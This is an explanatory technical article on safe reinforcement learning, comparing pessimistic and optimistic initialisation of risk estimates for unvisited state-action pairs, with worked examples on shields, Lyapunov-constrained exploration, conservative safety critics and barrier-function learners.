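# Unvisited states in safe reinforcement learning: optimistic and pessimistic initialisation of safety estimates

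## Why a learner must assume something about states it has never visited

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trying actions and tracking the results. Safe reinforcement learning deals with tasks in which some outcomes are unacceptable, such as a robot falling down a stairwell or a chemical plant overheating. In the simplest setting, the agent keeps a table with one entry for each action in each situation and corrects the entries as it gains experience.

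An agent that stores a safety estimate for every action has estimates for untried actions from the start, and it acts on them just as it does on the rest. If untried actions are initially estimated to be dangerous, the agent may never learn that some are harmless, but if they are estimated to be safe, it will find the dangerous ones by taking them.

### The table and its update rule

The standard description of such a task is a finite Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states (such as the squares of a grid), a finite set of actions, a reward for each step, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A state-action pair, or pair for short, is a state together with one action available in it. A grid of 100 squares with four moves in each has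 400 pairs. A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of choosing each action in each state.

The agent looks for a policy with a high return, which is the total reward it collects, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Its Q-table holds, for each pair, an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking that action and acting as well as possible afterwards. Q-learning, which Regehr and Ayoub (2021), in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely*, credit to Watkins and Dayan, fills in this table without knowing the probabilities P. After a step that brings reward r and leads to state s′, it changes a single entry:

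Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · (largest Q(s′, a′) over actions a′) ]

Here α is the learning rate, the weight given to the new evidence relative to the old entry. The new evidence includes another entry from the same table, so an error in one entry spreads to its neighbours. Each update changes one entry and leaves all the others as they were. This is easy to overlook, so *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states it in a separate equation.

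### Risk as a number in a table

A designer could discourage crashes by attaching a large negative reward to them, and an agent that learns well will then tend to avoid them. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, object that this leaves the designer ignorant of how probable a crash still is. They keep danger apart from reward. The designer marks certain states as unsafe (they call them error states), and the risk of a state under a policy is the probability that an agent following the policy from there ever enters one. For a pair, the risk is an average over the states that may come next:

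R(s, a) = sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) · ρ(s′)

ρ(s′) is 1 if s′ is unsafe and 0 if the task has ended harmlessly there. Otherwise it is the risk of the action the policy takes in s′, which for the most cautious policy is the smallest available R(s′, a′). Risk is not discounted, so a crash a hundred steps away counts as much as a crash on the next step.

An agent that knows every unsafe state may still have to learn which state-action pairs make reaching one unavoidable. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2020) gives the example of a tightrope walker who has lost balance and has not yet fallen, but can no longer avoid falling.

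It can learn this with the same kind of rule that it uses for reward:

R(s, a) ← (1 − α) · R(s, a) + α · ρ(s′)

with ρ(s′) now read off the table itself. The resulting entry is the risk estimate for the pair, a number from 0 to 1. Alongside it the designer sets a risk threshold, the highest probability of reaching an unsafe state that he or she will tolerate. The blunt way to enforce the threshold is to block every action whose estimate lies above it. A component that does this whatever the learning agent prefers is a shield.

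### What the table holds before any data arrive

A table has to contain something from the start, and programmers often fill a new one with zeros. The meaning of a zero depends on what the table stores. Where rewards are never negative, zero is the lowest possible return, so an untried pair looks as unrewarding as possible and the start is pessimistic. In a table of risks, zero means certain safety, the most optimistic start possible. The convergence proof for the shielding method in *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) starts this way, with every pair's entry in the table of safety costs set to zero. Other methods, such as the one in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026), store the probability of staying safe, and in such a table a zero would mean certain disaster.

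For risk, then, pessimistic initialisation means starting unvisited pairs near 1, and optimistic initialisation means starting them near 0. (Used of reward, optimistic initialisation means starting with a high expected return, which draws the agent towards whatever it has not tried.)

Suppose a harmless action leads to a state of known risk 0, but its entry in a table of risk estimates starts at 1. The agent's learning rate is 0.1, and it may not take actions with an estimated risk above 0.2. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications* (Huh and Yang, 2020) uses the same threshold in its experiments, and its Lyapunov-based method also starts by assuming danger. Each trial would multiply the estimate by 0.9, bringing it to 0.206 after 15 trials and below the threshold, to 0.185, after 16. But the threshold blocks the action from the outset, so the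 agent never tries it and the estimate stays at 1.

If the action leads straight to an unsafe state and its estimate starts at 0, the first crash raises the estimate to 0.1, the second to 0.19 and the third to 0.271. The action is blocked only after the third crash. Reaching that point requires someone to return the agent to the start after each crash, which happens in Geibel and Wysotzki's setting but not with a real helicopter.

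| Starting estimate | Harmless action | Fatal action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stays off limits; 16 safe trials would clear it | Stays off limits, rightly |
| 0.5 | Stays off limits; 9 safe trials would clear it | Stays off limits, rightly |
| 0.19 | Agent uses it freely | One crash, then off limits |
| 0 | Agent uses it freely | Three crashes, then off limits |

The middle rows show that, with a threshold of 0.2, a seemingly neutral initial estimate of 0.5 has the same effect as an estimate of 1, because all that matters is whether the estimate is above the threshold. If it is, the agent avoids every harmless action it has not tried; otherwise, it crashes at least once for each fatal action. A higher learning rate reduces the number of crashes per fatal action to one, but not to zero.

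The problem is worse in a full table, because the neighbouring entries are guesses too. If every cell starts at 1, the agent may learn nothing from safely trying a harmless action. The action leads to a state whose own actions all stand at 1, so the rule averages 1 with 1. With optimistic initialisation, the agent can be slow to learn that an action is dangerous. Suppose the fatal action leads to a state whose only exit is the crash, one step later. The effect of the crash must then pass back through two cells, and the first action's estimate exceeds 0.2 only after nine crashes.

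Blocking also makes some overestimates of risk permanent. Suppose an action has a true risk of 0.1, which the designer is willing to tolerate, and its estimated risk starts at 0. With a constant learning rate, three crashes in a row will push the estimate above 0.2 whatever it was before, and given enough trials such a run will eventually occur. The agent then blocks the action and collects no more data that could correct the estimate. Bad luck alone can therefore leave the action permanently blocked after an optimistic start, as it would be after a pessimistic one.

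Ascari and colleagues use a softer rule than blocking. They multiply the probability of each choice by its estimated safety and then rescale the probabilities. (Their choices are "options", routines of several actions that run until a stopping condition is met.) A choice with an estimated safety of 0.5 still gets tried, though less often than one proven safe, so its estimate can recover, but a choice that starts at exactly 0 never gets tried. The softer rule keeps harmless actions from being permanently excluded, but the learner will sometimes take fatal ones.

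### Two environments that look the same

One might hope that a cleverer learner could avoid the choice altogether. A short argument shows that none can.

Two environments may differ only in one state-action pair that the agent has not tried, such as going through a door at the end of a corridor. Going through destroys the agent in the first environment but is the only way to the goal in the second. Until the agent goes through, it observes the same things in both environments and so behaves the same way. It therefore fails in one of them, either by going through the door in the first or by never going through it in the second.

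Choosing at random does not help. Let p be the probability that the agent ever goes through the door. The two environments look the same to the agent until it does, so p is the same in both. The probability of destruction in the first is then at least p, and the probability of missing the goal in the second is at least 1 − p, so these probabilities add up to at least 1. An agent that keeps to a risk threshold of 0.2 in the first environment will therefore reach the goal in the second with probability at most 0.2.

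The argument applies to any rule for exploring, with or without tables and learning rates. The starting value of a cell is just one way of fixing p. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a closely related problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the learner cannot tell which is which. Roderick and colleagues conclude that without some prior knowledge, nobody can guarantee that even the first step of learning is safe.

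The two environments need not be equally likely. A designer who has seen many doors may judge the fatal kind to be very rare and let the agent through, which is reasonable and may do well on average. But the designer is then using prior knowledge to guess which environment the agent is in, and an agent that does meet a fatal door has no guarantee of safety.

### The knowledge that breaks the tie

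To get safety and completeness together, the designer has to supply something that rules out one of the two environments, or that lets the agent tell them apart from a distance. The literature has used several things for the purpose:

- A safe seed, meaning states or a policy that the designer knows to be safe before learning starts. This protects the first steps and gives the agent somewhere to practise. On its own it leaves the door as much of a mystery as before.
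- A measure of similarity between states or pairs. If this door works almost exactly like one inside the safe seed, the agent can experiment on that one and carry the result over.
- A known transition graph, which records the next states that are possible after each pair and leaves out their probabilities. If no route beyond the door leads to an unsafe state, the fatal environment drops out.
- A full model, probabilities included. The designer can then compute every risk before the agent moves, and the agent no longer needs to visit a pair to know its risk.

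Plaut and colleagues classify the approaches slightly differently. Besides prior knowledge, they list outside help, the approach they choose themselves, in which the agent asks a mentor what to do in unfamiliar situations. They also list the most common assumption, that every error is recoverable, which is often expressed as a requirement that the agent can get from any state to any other. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, point out that such an environment poses no real danger, since the agent can recover from every mistake. The assumption resolves the two-environment argument by excluding the first environment.

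Any of these assumptions can be false. A door may resemble the others and still open on a lift shaft, and a transition graph may omit a possible transition. A method's guarantee is only as reliable as the knowledge it starts from, and if the designer supplies less of that knowledge, the method must learn more by visiting unknown states.

### Safe when, and after how much data?

Papers in this field use the phrase "safety guarantee" for several different things, and the differences bear directly on unvisited pairs.

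Safety during training is different from safety of the final policy. Roderick and colleagues observe that many methods, including those built on constrained Markov decision processes (where the agent maximises reward subject to a limit on some cost), can learn about danger in an unknown environment but guarantee safety only at deployment, after learning ends. That may be enough for an agent that trains in a simulator, where a crash does no damage, but it is of little use to an agent that learns on the real machine. Plaut and colleagues grant that one could train entirely in settings where every error is recoverable, but doubt that this suffices for very general agents, which will meet unfamiliar situations after release.

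Even a safety guarantee that covers training can be weaker than it sounds. If a method allows a 0.001 chance of a dangerous action at each step, independently, a run of 1,000 steps has about a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one, and an endless run contains one with certainty. Roderick and colleagues therefore require a guarantee for the whole run. Under their criterion, Safe-PAC-MDP, the agent must have a probability of at least 1 − δ of never taking a dangerous action, however long it runs. The number of steps at which it does noticeably worse than the best safe policy must also be bounded by a polynomial in quantities such as the number of states. This second requirement is needed because an agent could satisfy the first by sitting still in its safe seed.

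Guarantees also differ in whether they hold after a finite amount of data or only in the limit. Goodall and Belardinelli prove both kinds. When their method estimates the transition probabilities from experience, it respects the risk limits with high probability once every state-action pair has been visited a certain number of times, and they state how that number grows with the number of states and the length of the look-ahead. They also prove that the shield converges to the correct one as the visits continue forever. In that proof, the test for whether an action is safe may be wrong at first, and it stops being wrong after some finite time, which may be random. Nobody watching the agent can tell whether that time has come. Safety holds from the first step of training only in the version that receives the true transition probabilities in advance.

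The oldest guarantees for Q-learning are limit theorems, which hold whatever values the table starts with. They don't settle which starting values to use for unvisited states, because they require the agent to visit every state-action pair infinitely often. The version in *Reinforcement Learning* also requires bounded rewards and places two conditions on the learning rates for each pair. The rates must sum to infinity, so that early errors disappear, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that random noise dies down. Under these conditions, the table converges to the true values with probability 1. *A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning* (2021) adds that the visits may come in any order.

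The third condition excludes unvisited pairs, so a shield that permanently blocks a pair violates it. With a learning rate of 0.1, the starting value in a cell has a weight of 0.9 to the power n after n visits. That is about 0.35 after ten visits and practically zero after a hundred. With no visits the weight is 1, so the cell still contains the programmer's guess. The theorem's guarantee that the guess fades covers only cells that the agent keeps returning to.

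An agent that visited every state-action pair would be no safer, because it would have to visit the fatal ones too. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) criticises Geibel's method of learning risk by trial for this reason. The agent must repeatedly enter error states, such as car collisions and helicopter crashes, before it can estimate the probability of entering them.

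Cohen and colleagues prove a version of the same point for a far wider class of environments than finite tables. They consider agents that are certain to approach optimal behaviour in any environment a computer could simulate, and they assume that the actual environment offers no way to secure near-perfect reward forever. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, so with probability 1 it ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it can no longer even bring about its own destruction. This loss does not count against the agent under the usual definition of optimality in the limit, which compares it with the best that anyone could do from its present position. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) remarks that once an agent is caught in a trap, all its actions are equally bad, so all of them count as optimal.

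## Assuming danger: a Q-table that starts near certain failure

Huh and Yang write that, for an agent with a blank table, it is "a safe choice" to assume that every unvisited state leads to an unsafe one with high probability. Their agent therefore starts with a risk estimate close to 1 in every cell. It also starts with a baseline policy from the designer, which serves as its safe seed.

The agent collects no reward. Most safe learning methods explore to find reward inside a region they have already judged safe, whereas this one explores to find how far that region extends. It aims to find the largest possible safe set, which consists of every state from which some policy keeps the risk at or below the threshold θ. It has to do this without knowing the transition probabilities, and the policies it uses while learning should also respect the threshold.

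### An allowance of risk for each step

To improve its policy, the agent has to switch to one it has never run. The switch is acceptable if every state in the current safe set still has a risk of at most θ under the new policy, but the agent cannot measure this in advance. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) gives a condition that the agent can check one state at a time. The idea comes from control theory, where a Lyapunov function tracks a quantity, such as energy, that a system steadily loses.

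Here the function L puts an upper bound on the risk of each state. Its value is 0 once an episode (one run of the task) has ended harmlessly, and at least 1 at an unsafe state. A policy π meets the Lyapunov condition if, at every other state s,

sum over a of π(a | s) · [ sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) · L(s′) ] ≤ L(s)

The condition requires that L not rise on average from one step to the next. Suppose L is 0.2 in the starting state. Every episode ends either harmlessly, with L at 0, or at an unsafe state, with L at 1 or more. If more than a fifth of episodes ended at an unsafe state, the average final value of L would exceed 0.2, which the condition rules out. The risk from any state is therefore at most L, and the policy keeps to the threshold wherever L is at most θ.

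Huh and Yang build L from two properties of the current policy: V(s), the risk of state s, and T(s), the expected number of steps until the episode ends, whether safely or in failure.

ε = smallest value of [θ − V(s)] / T(s) over the states s in the safe set

L(s) = V(s) + ε · T(s)

The numerator is the slack, the extra risk that the designer would still tolerate at s. Dividing it by the expected time to termination gives an allowance per step, ε, which Huh and Yang call the auxiliary cost. They take the smallest value, which keeps L at or below θ throughout the safe set but also makes the allowance zero everywhere if any state's risk is already at the threshold.

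With L in hand, the agent updates its policy separately at each state. It picks the new probabilities π′(a | s) that

minimise: sum over a of π′(a | s) · R(s, a)

subject to: sum over a of [π′(a | s) − π(a | s)] · [R(s, a) + ε · T(s, a)] ≤ ε

where R(s, a) is the risk estimate from the table and T(s, a) comes from a second table, which holds the expected time to termination after each action. The objective and the constraint are both weighted sums of the probabilities, so this is a linear programme, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly. The old policy always qualifies, because it makes the left side of the constraint zero. A new policy may be worse than the old one by at most ε at each step, and "worse" takes in time as well as risk. An action that prolongs the episode uses up some of the allowance even if it is harmless in itself.

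If the agent knows V and T exactly, the safe set never shrinks. L is at most θ at every state in the current safe set, and the new policy meets the Lyapunov condition, so its risk at each of those states is also at most θ. They therefore all remain in the safe set, and others may join them.

This argument still holds if unvisited states are presumed dangerous. If L is 1 at such a state and never above 1 anywhere, the condition holds there whatever the agent does next, because an average of numbers no greater than 1 cannot exceed 1. An estimate that is too high restricts what the agent can do, but only one that is too low can put it in danger. The problem is that the argument requires the estimate to be exact. Huh and Yang rely on the standard convergence theorem for Q-learning, which requires infinitely many visits to every state-action pair, and an agent following their safest policy does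 not make those visits.

### Five squares in a row

The linear programme minimises the risk estimate. At the border of the safe set, the estimate is near 0 for actions that lead back inside and near 1 for actions that lead out, so the programme always selects an action that leads back. The agent therefore collects no data outside the set, and the high estimates there do not change. Huh and Yang's first algorithm, Lyapunov safety specification, uses only this update and tends to confine the agent to states it has already explored.

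A corridor of five squares, *a* to *e*, illustrates the remedy. The agent has learned that moving left from *a*, *b* or *c* carries no risk. It has never visited *d* or *e*, so their risk estimates are 1. At *c*, it moves right with probability θ and left otherwise, so the risk is at most θ even if *d* is fatal. If the agent keeps coming back unharmed, the estimate for *d* falls and *d* joins the safe set.

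The second algorithm uses the safest policy to mark out the safe set and adds an exploratory policy to gather data. The exploratory policy obeys the same constraint but maximises the risk estimate instead of minimising it, so at the border of the safe set its estimated risk reaches the allowed limit. To do this, it never needs to mix more than two actions.

The corridor example works as described if the agent passes *c* only once. The drawing uses a threshold of 0.1, but the experiments use 0.2. At 0.2, an agent that passes *c* three times and tries the unknown step with probability 0.2 each time has a 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8 per cent chance of trying it at least once. If *d* is fatal, the probability of failure is then far above the threshold.

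The Lyapunov constraint prevents this within an episode, at the price of a smaller probability on each pass. Suppose an episode ends when the agent steps left out of *a*. Under the always-left policy the expected times from *a*, *b* and *c* are 1, 2 and 3 steps, and the risk is 0 at all of them. The allowance ε is then 0.2/3, or 0.067, and L is 0.067 at *a*, 0.133 at *b* and 0.2 at *c*. With L at 1 in the unvisited squares, the constraint at *c* requires that

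p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0.133 ≤ 0.2

where p is the probability of going right. The agent may therefore try the unknown step with a probability of 0.077, well short of 0.2. The constraint also limits its chances of turning back towards *c* to one half at *b* and one half at *a*. If it uses all of these permissions to the full, the probability that it ever enters *d* from *c*, over however many passes, comes to exactly 0.2. (With p at 0.2 and the same wandering, it would be 43 per cent.) An agent that always walked straight out after its first pass could have tried the step with probability 0.2 and still kept to the threshold. Huh and Yang acknowledge that their constraint is stronger than it needs to be.

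The formal statement of the growth result is looser than the constraint in the linear programme. It requires only that the average of L after one step be at most θ at each state of the safe set. In the corridor, an agent could meet that requirement while turning back from *a* and *b* 99 times in 100, and it would then almost certainly enter *d*. The algorithms avoid this flaw because the linear programme enforces the full condition.

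The analysis so far covers a single episode. After three episodes that each use the full 0.2, the chance of having entered *d* is back to 48.8 per cent, and after twenty it is 98.8 per cent. This is how the agent finds out if *d* is harmless, but if *d* is fatal, the agent will almost certainly crash there eventually, and the algorithm assumes that someone then resets it. Presuming danger while exploring deliberately therefore limits the risk of a crash in each episode but does not prevent crashes.

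The exploratory policy seeks out high risk estimates, but a cell's estimate can be high either because the action is untried or because it has led to a crash every time. The policy treats both cases the same, so it will use part of its allowance on dangers already known to the agent. It also does little to bring the agent to the border in the first place. The exact solution to the exploration problem would draw the agent back towards *c*, but computing it takes many rounds of evaluation, so Huh and Yang apply a single round. In the corridor, the resulting policy favours going right only at *c*, because the squares next to *a* and *b* all have an estimated risk of 0.

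### A hundred million steps with a double integrator

Huh and Yang tested the tables on a double integrator, a standard control problem in which a point moves along a line and the agent sets its acceleration. To make the task uncertain, they replaced the chosen acceleration with full thrust in the same direction half the time. A state is unsafe if the point's position is outside the range from −1 to 1 or its velocity is outside the range from −0.5 to 0.5, and an episode ends harmlessly when the point comes almost to rest near the middle. They divided positions, velocities and accelerations into a grid and computed the true risks from the known dynamics to check the agent's safe set against the real one.

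Each table entry started as a random number between 0.99 and 1, and the threshold was 0.2. The agent updated its policy 100 times, once every million steps, and Huh and Yang repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds. The exploratory algorithm recognised 44 per cent of the true safe set on average. Ordinary Q-learning, which also minimised risk but had neither the Lyapunov constraint nor an exploratory policy, recognised 34 per cent.

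After a hundred million steps, the better method still classed more than half of the truly safe states as dangerous, even though the problem had only two state variables. The ten-point gain measures the benefit of exploring at the border but not the effect of the starting value, because all the methods began with the same pessimistic table and Huh and Yang report no comparison with a table that started near 0.

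Most of the gain came early, which Huh and Yang attribute to the border becoming harder to reach as the safe set grows. The shrinking allowance probably also contributes, since a larger safe set includes more states with a risk just under 0.2, and the state with the least slack per step determines ε for all of them.

They report that no agent broke the safety requirement during learning, but they add a caveat. Episodes stopped at a time limit, and without it the record might have been worse. (Their discussion gives the limit as 200 steps and their list of settings as 1,000.)

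### How unsafe states got into the safe set

Each method classed some unsafe states as safe, although starting every entry near 1 should make such mistakes rare. In the best runs, the share of unsafe states in the estimated safe set was 5 per cent higher for the exploratory algorithm than for ordinary Q-learning. Huh and Yang attribute most of the errors to the general limits of tabular Q-learning.

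A pessimistic initial value keeps a Q-table entry from understating risk only while the entry has few visits. After that, the entry is a running average of noisy outcomes and other approximate entries, so a modest run of lucky outcomes can bring the estimate for a state with a true risk of 0.25 below 0.2.

Discounting systematically lowers the risk estimates. Huh and Yang define risk without a discount but use one in their experiments to speed up learning. A discount factor γ has the same effect as adding a probability of 1 − γ, at every step, that the episode ends harmlessly, which cannot happen in the real task. For the integrator they set γ to 0.9999. A crash 1,000 steps away then counts for about 90 per cent of its probability, so a state with a true risk of 0.22 would get an estimate of 0.199 and pass as safe. This can misclassify only states slightly above the threshold. The distortion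 is larger in their robot-arm experiment, where γ is 0.999 and episodes last up to 300 steps. A crash at the end of a 300-step episode counts for 74 per cent of its probability, so a state with a true risk of 0.26 would pass.

The direction of the error depends on what the agent estimates. In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent estimates the probability of reaching a goal while avoiding danger. Discounting lowers this estimate, which makes the agent too cautious, and a compensation factor removes much of the excess caution.

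Dropping the discount creates a different problem for a pessimistic start. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2024) studies the undiscounted case for deterministic transitions, where each state-action pair is either safe or doomed. A table that starts with 1 in every cell already satisfies the update rule, so updating never changes it. The paper proves that every other solution describes a region in which the agent can stay safe forever and which it cannot enter from outside, so the all-dangerous solution is the only spurious one.

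They solve this by training on some states that the designer knows to be safe. In Huh and Yang's method, harmless endings serve the same purpose, because their entries are fixed at 0 and low estimates spread backwards from them. But surviving until the time limit does not fix any entry at 0. If an agent circles forever through harmless states, only the discount lowers its estimates, and with γ at 0.9999 it takes about 16,000 successive reductions to bring them from 1 to 0.2. Castellano and colleagues still object to discounting because it makes the estimates less accurate, which leads designers to set stricter thresholds that restrict exploration further.

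### Starting values in a neural network

A robot arm has too many possible positions and speeds for a table, so researchers instead use a neural network, called a safety critic, to estimate risk from the state and action. All its estimates depend on the same weights, so an update at a visited state-action pair also changes the estimates at unvisited pairs. The designer can choose the initial estimates for unvisited pairs but has little control over how long they last.

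*Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (2020) describes the corresponding problem for reward. Adjusting a network's final bias, a constant added to the output, can make its estimates start high. But after a little training, the estimates for novel state-action pairs may no longer be high, and one cannot predict how they will compare with those for familiar pairs. The same reasoning applies to a risk estimate that starts at 1.

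Huh and Yang set the bias in every layer of their safety critic to 1 for a simulated two-joint arm whose tip must not stray too far to either side. Almost every state-action pair then had an estimated risk of 1, and the initial safe set was empty. They also trained only the critics for the first 100,000 steps, leaving the policy unchanged, and drew a fifth of every training batch from unsafe samples so that the network would not forget known dangers. If fewer than 80 of the last 100 episodes had been safe, the agent fell back on its safest policy.

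Over ten seeds, the exploratory algorithm wrongly classed an average of 4.1 per cent of all states as safe, compared with 7.3 per cent for the baseline and 5.2 per cent for the Lyapunov method without exploration. Its best run recognised 77.7 per cent of the true safe set, 13.4 per cent above the baseline's best. Results varied widely between seeds, and Huh and Yang suggest running several and keeping the best. That is reasonable in a simulator where the true safe set is known, but on a real arm each extra seed requires another round of risky exploration, and there is no known safe set to compare the runs against.

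One method that starts pessimistically trains two safety critics and uses the lower of the two risk estimates, to stop errors from inflating the risk. This works against the pessimistic start. *Recovery RL* (2020) also trains two critics but uses the higher estimate, on the grounds that a safety estimate should err towards danger.

### Keeping a network pessimistic, and the cost of doing so

If training gradually erases a pessimistic initialisation, the designer can build pessimism into the training. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, add a term to the critic's training objective that raises the estimated risk of actions the current policy would choose and lowers that of actions already in the data. An action that the policy favours but has rarely tried therefore keeps a high estimate, even as the network learns about other states and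 actions. Before acting, the agent samples up to 100 actions until it finds one whose estimated risk is below a threshold. If it finds none, it takes the one with the lowest estimate.

On simulated navigation, manipulation and walking tasks, this method cut the rate of catastrophic failures by up to half compared with earlier methods. Stricter thresholds reduced failures but slowed learning, and some failures occurred even with the tolerated probability set to 0. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute these mainly to the critic's errors early in training, when the added term has had little data to work on. They also say that an agent must fail a few times if a failure signal is its only information about danger.

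More recently, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) argued in *Safe But Not Sorry* that such critics are too cautious, because raising all the estimates flattens the differences between them. The policy improves by following the slope of the estimated cost (a running total of violations) towards safer actions, and a nearly flat surface offers little guidance. In a driving task with hazards, they compared the slopes in each critic's cost map with the true ones. The mean squared error was 1.95 for the conservative critic and 0.58 for an ordinary one, even though the conservative critic was the best of those tested at separating safe from unsafe areas.

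Bethell and colleagues apply caution selectively. For each pair in the data they estimate how much a small change to that sample would alter the critic, as a measure of uncertainty, and they raise the cost estimates more where uncertainty is high. Where the predicted cost is above average, they double the weight. This brought the slope error down to 0.10. The effect on behaviour was more mixed:

| Task (cost limit) | Conservative critic: reward / cost | Selective critic: reward / cost |
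|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 (1.0) | 6.56 / 1.03 | 6.55 / 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 (5.0) | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| CarButton1 (5.0) | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
| CarButton2 (5.0) | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
| FetchReach (5.0) | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah (0.1) | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

The selective critic had the lower cost in five of the six tasks, but its average cost stayed within the limit in only two. In the button tasks, costs varied by more than 2 between episodes, so the small differences mean little. The reduction of about 40 per cent in violations that Bethell and colleagues advertise matches their comparison with an agent that has no safety mechanism.

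For the most uncertain state-action pairs, their method interpolates a cost from the nearest pairs for which the critic's uncertainty is low, instead of presuming danger. This assumes that neighbouring states are alike. Without the interpolation, the average cost in CarButton2 rose from 6.32 to 8.02.

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains four cost critics and uses the most pessimistic estimate, so the shield becomes stricter where the critics disagree. This is a heuristic, and it offers no protection at an unfamiliar state-action pair where all four critics make the same mistake.

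*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) observes that overestimates of cost do not spread far, because the policy avoids the actions whose cost is overestimated. Its method favours overestimates where violations are likely and lowers them when they become excessive. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) finds that stronger pessimism during learning makes an agent keep to its constraint more reliably. It also adds a separate reward for exploring.

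The designer can also make the starting value matter less by training the critic before the agent begins its task. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) does this, and states that the agent must try unsafe pairs during this training if it is to avoid them later. Ascari and colleagues compared training the critic beforehand with training it during the task, in a simulated city where the agent's steering sometimes failed. Compared with a standard method that penalises violations, their shield reduced violations by 99 per cent when the critic was trained beforehand and by 80 per cent when it learned during the task.

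In the tabular version of the critic, every option starts with an estimated safety of 0.5. When the critic learns online, the first visit to an option replaces all or nearly all of that value. If all the options in a state have the same estimate, it cancels out when the rule rescales the probabilities, and the agent behaves as if it had no shield. The initial estimate therefore affects behaviour only once the agent has tried some of the options and can compare the rest with them.

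## Assuming safety: a learner that rules out actions only after damage

The opposite approach assumes that every untried action is safe and rules an action out only after it has caused damage. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, prove that such a learner finds every unsafe action within a finite expected number of trials and never rules out a safe one. They accept that some damage during training is unavoidable, since the agent starts without a model of its environment, and they bound the amount.

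### One state and several actions

The simplest version has a single state, so no action has delayed consequences. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, and each use of an action is called a pull. After every pull, the agent receives a damage signal of 1 or 0. Action a causes damage with a fixed probability p(a), which the agent does not know. Under the strictest requirement, the "flawless setting", an action is unsafe if p(a) is above zero.

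The agent keeps a candidate safe set, which initially contains every action. In each round it pulls an action from the set, and if the signal is 1, it removes that action permanently. It never removes a safe action, because a safe action never causes damage. It pulls an unsafe action a 1/p(a) times on average, and only the last pull causes damage.

Castellano and colleagues define exposure as the number of times the agent has pulled an unsafe action, whether or not damage followed. Adding up the averages gives their bound:

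expected exposure ≤ sum over the unsafe actions of 1/p(a)

Suppose there are ten actions, of which seven are harmless and three have damage probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01. The expected exposure is at most 2 + 10 + 100 = 112 pulls, and only three of those pulls cause damage. However long the agent runs, it can suffer no more damaging events than there are unsafe actions. (The Q-table with a learning rate of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.2 needed three crashes for a single fatal action.)

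If the third probability is one in a million, the bound rises to 1,000,012 pulls, still with three damaging events. The agent has a 99.9 per cent chance of pulling that action 1,000 times without an accident, and about a 90 per cent chance of doing so 100,000 times. Until an accident happens, the action stays in the candidate set, and the data do not distinguish it from the harmless actions. Ruling out a damage probability of one in a million with 95 per cent confidence takes about three million harmless pulls. This hardly matters for a single agent that runs only briefly, because it will probably never come to harm. But if 10,000 robots each perform the action 1,000 times without sharing data, about ten of them will have an accident.

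The exposure bound holds for any way of choosing among the candidates, even one that always picks the same harmless action. Finding all the unsafe actions requires the agent to keep trying everything left in the set. If it chooses uniformly, and no unsafe action has a damage probability below p_min, the expected number of rounds needed to remove all M unsafe actions out of K is at most

(1/p_min) · [ K/M + (K − 1)/(M − 1) + … + (K − M + 1)/1 ]

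For the ten actions above, with p_min at 0.01, this comes to 1,583 rounds, while the true average is about 820. (The published theorem replaces the sum with a simpler logarithmic expression, which is correct only with base-2 logarithms. With natural logarithms, it gives 724 rounds for one unsafe action in ten with a damage probability of 0.01, where the true average is 1,000.) A designer who doesn't know p_min cannot tell when the search is complete.

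### How a flag spreads backwards

In a task with many states, the harmful choice may come several steps before the harm. Castellano and colleagues therefore keep a table B(s, a), which they call a barrier function, with entries of either 0 or −∞. In the correct table, 0 means that some policy avoids damage with certainty after this action, and −∞ means that every policy leaves some chance of damage, however small. The algorithm starts with B = 0 for every state-action pair, which corresponds to a risk estimate of 0.

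After a step from s to s′ with damage signal d, the agent updates one entry:

B(s, a) ← B(s, a) + log(1 − d) + (largest B(s′, a′) over actions a′)

The logarithm is 0 if d is 0 and −∞ if d is 1. An entry therefore changes only if the step caused damage or led to a state where every action is already at −∞. The update has no learning rate, and no later evidence can raise an entry from −∞.

Suppose an agent on an icy slope slides from the top to the middle, then to the bottom, then into a wall, whatever it does. On the first run, it flags the bottom after the crash. On the second, it reaches the bottom, finds no unflagged action there, and flags the middle. On the third, it flags the step onto the slope. Each step of delay adds one more run, or several if the doomed states offer several actions, because the agent must flag them all. This is still faster than the Q-table described earlier, which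 needed nine crashes to block an action that led to a crash one step later.

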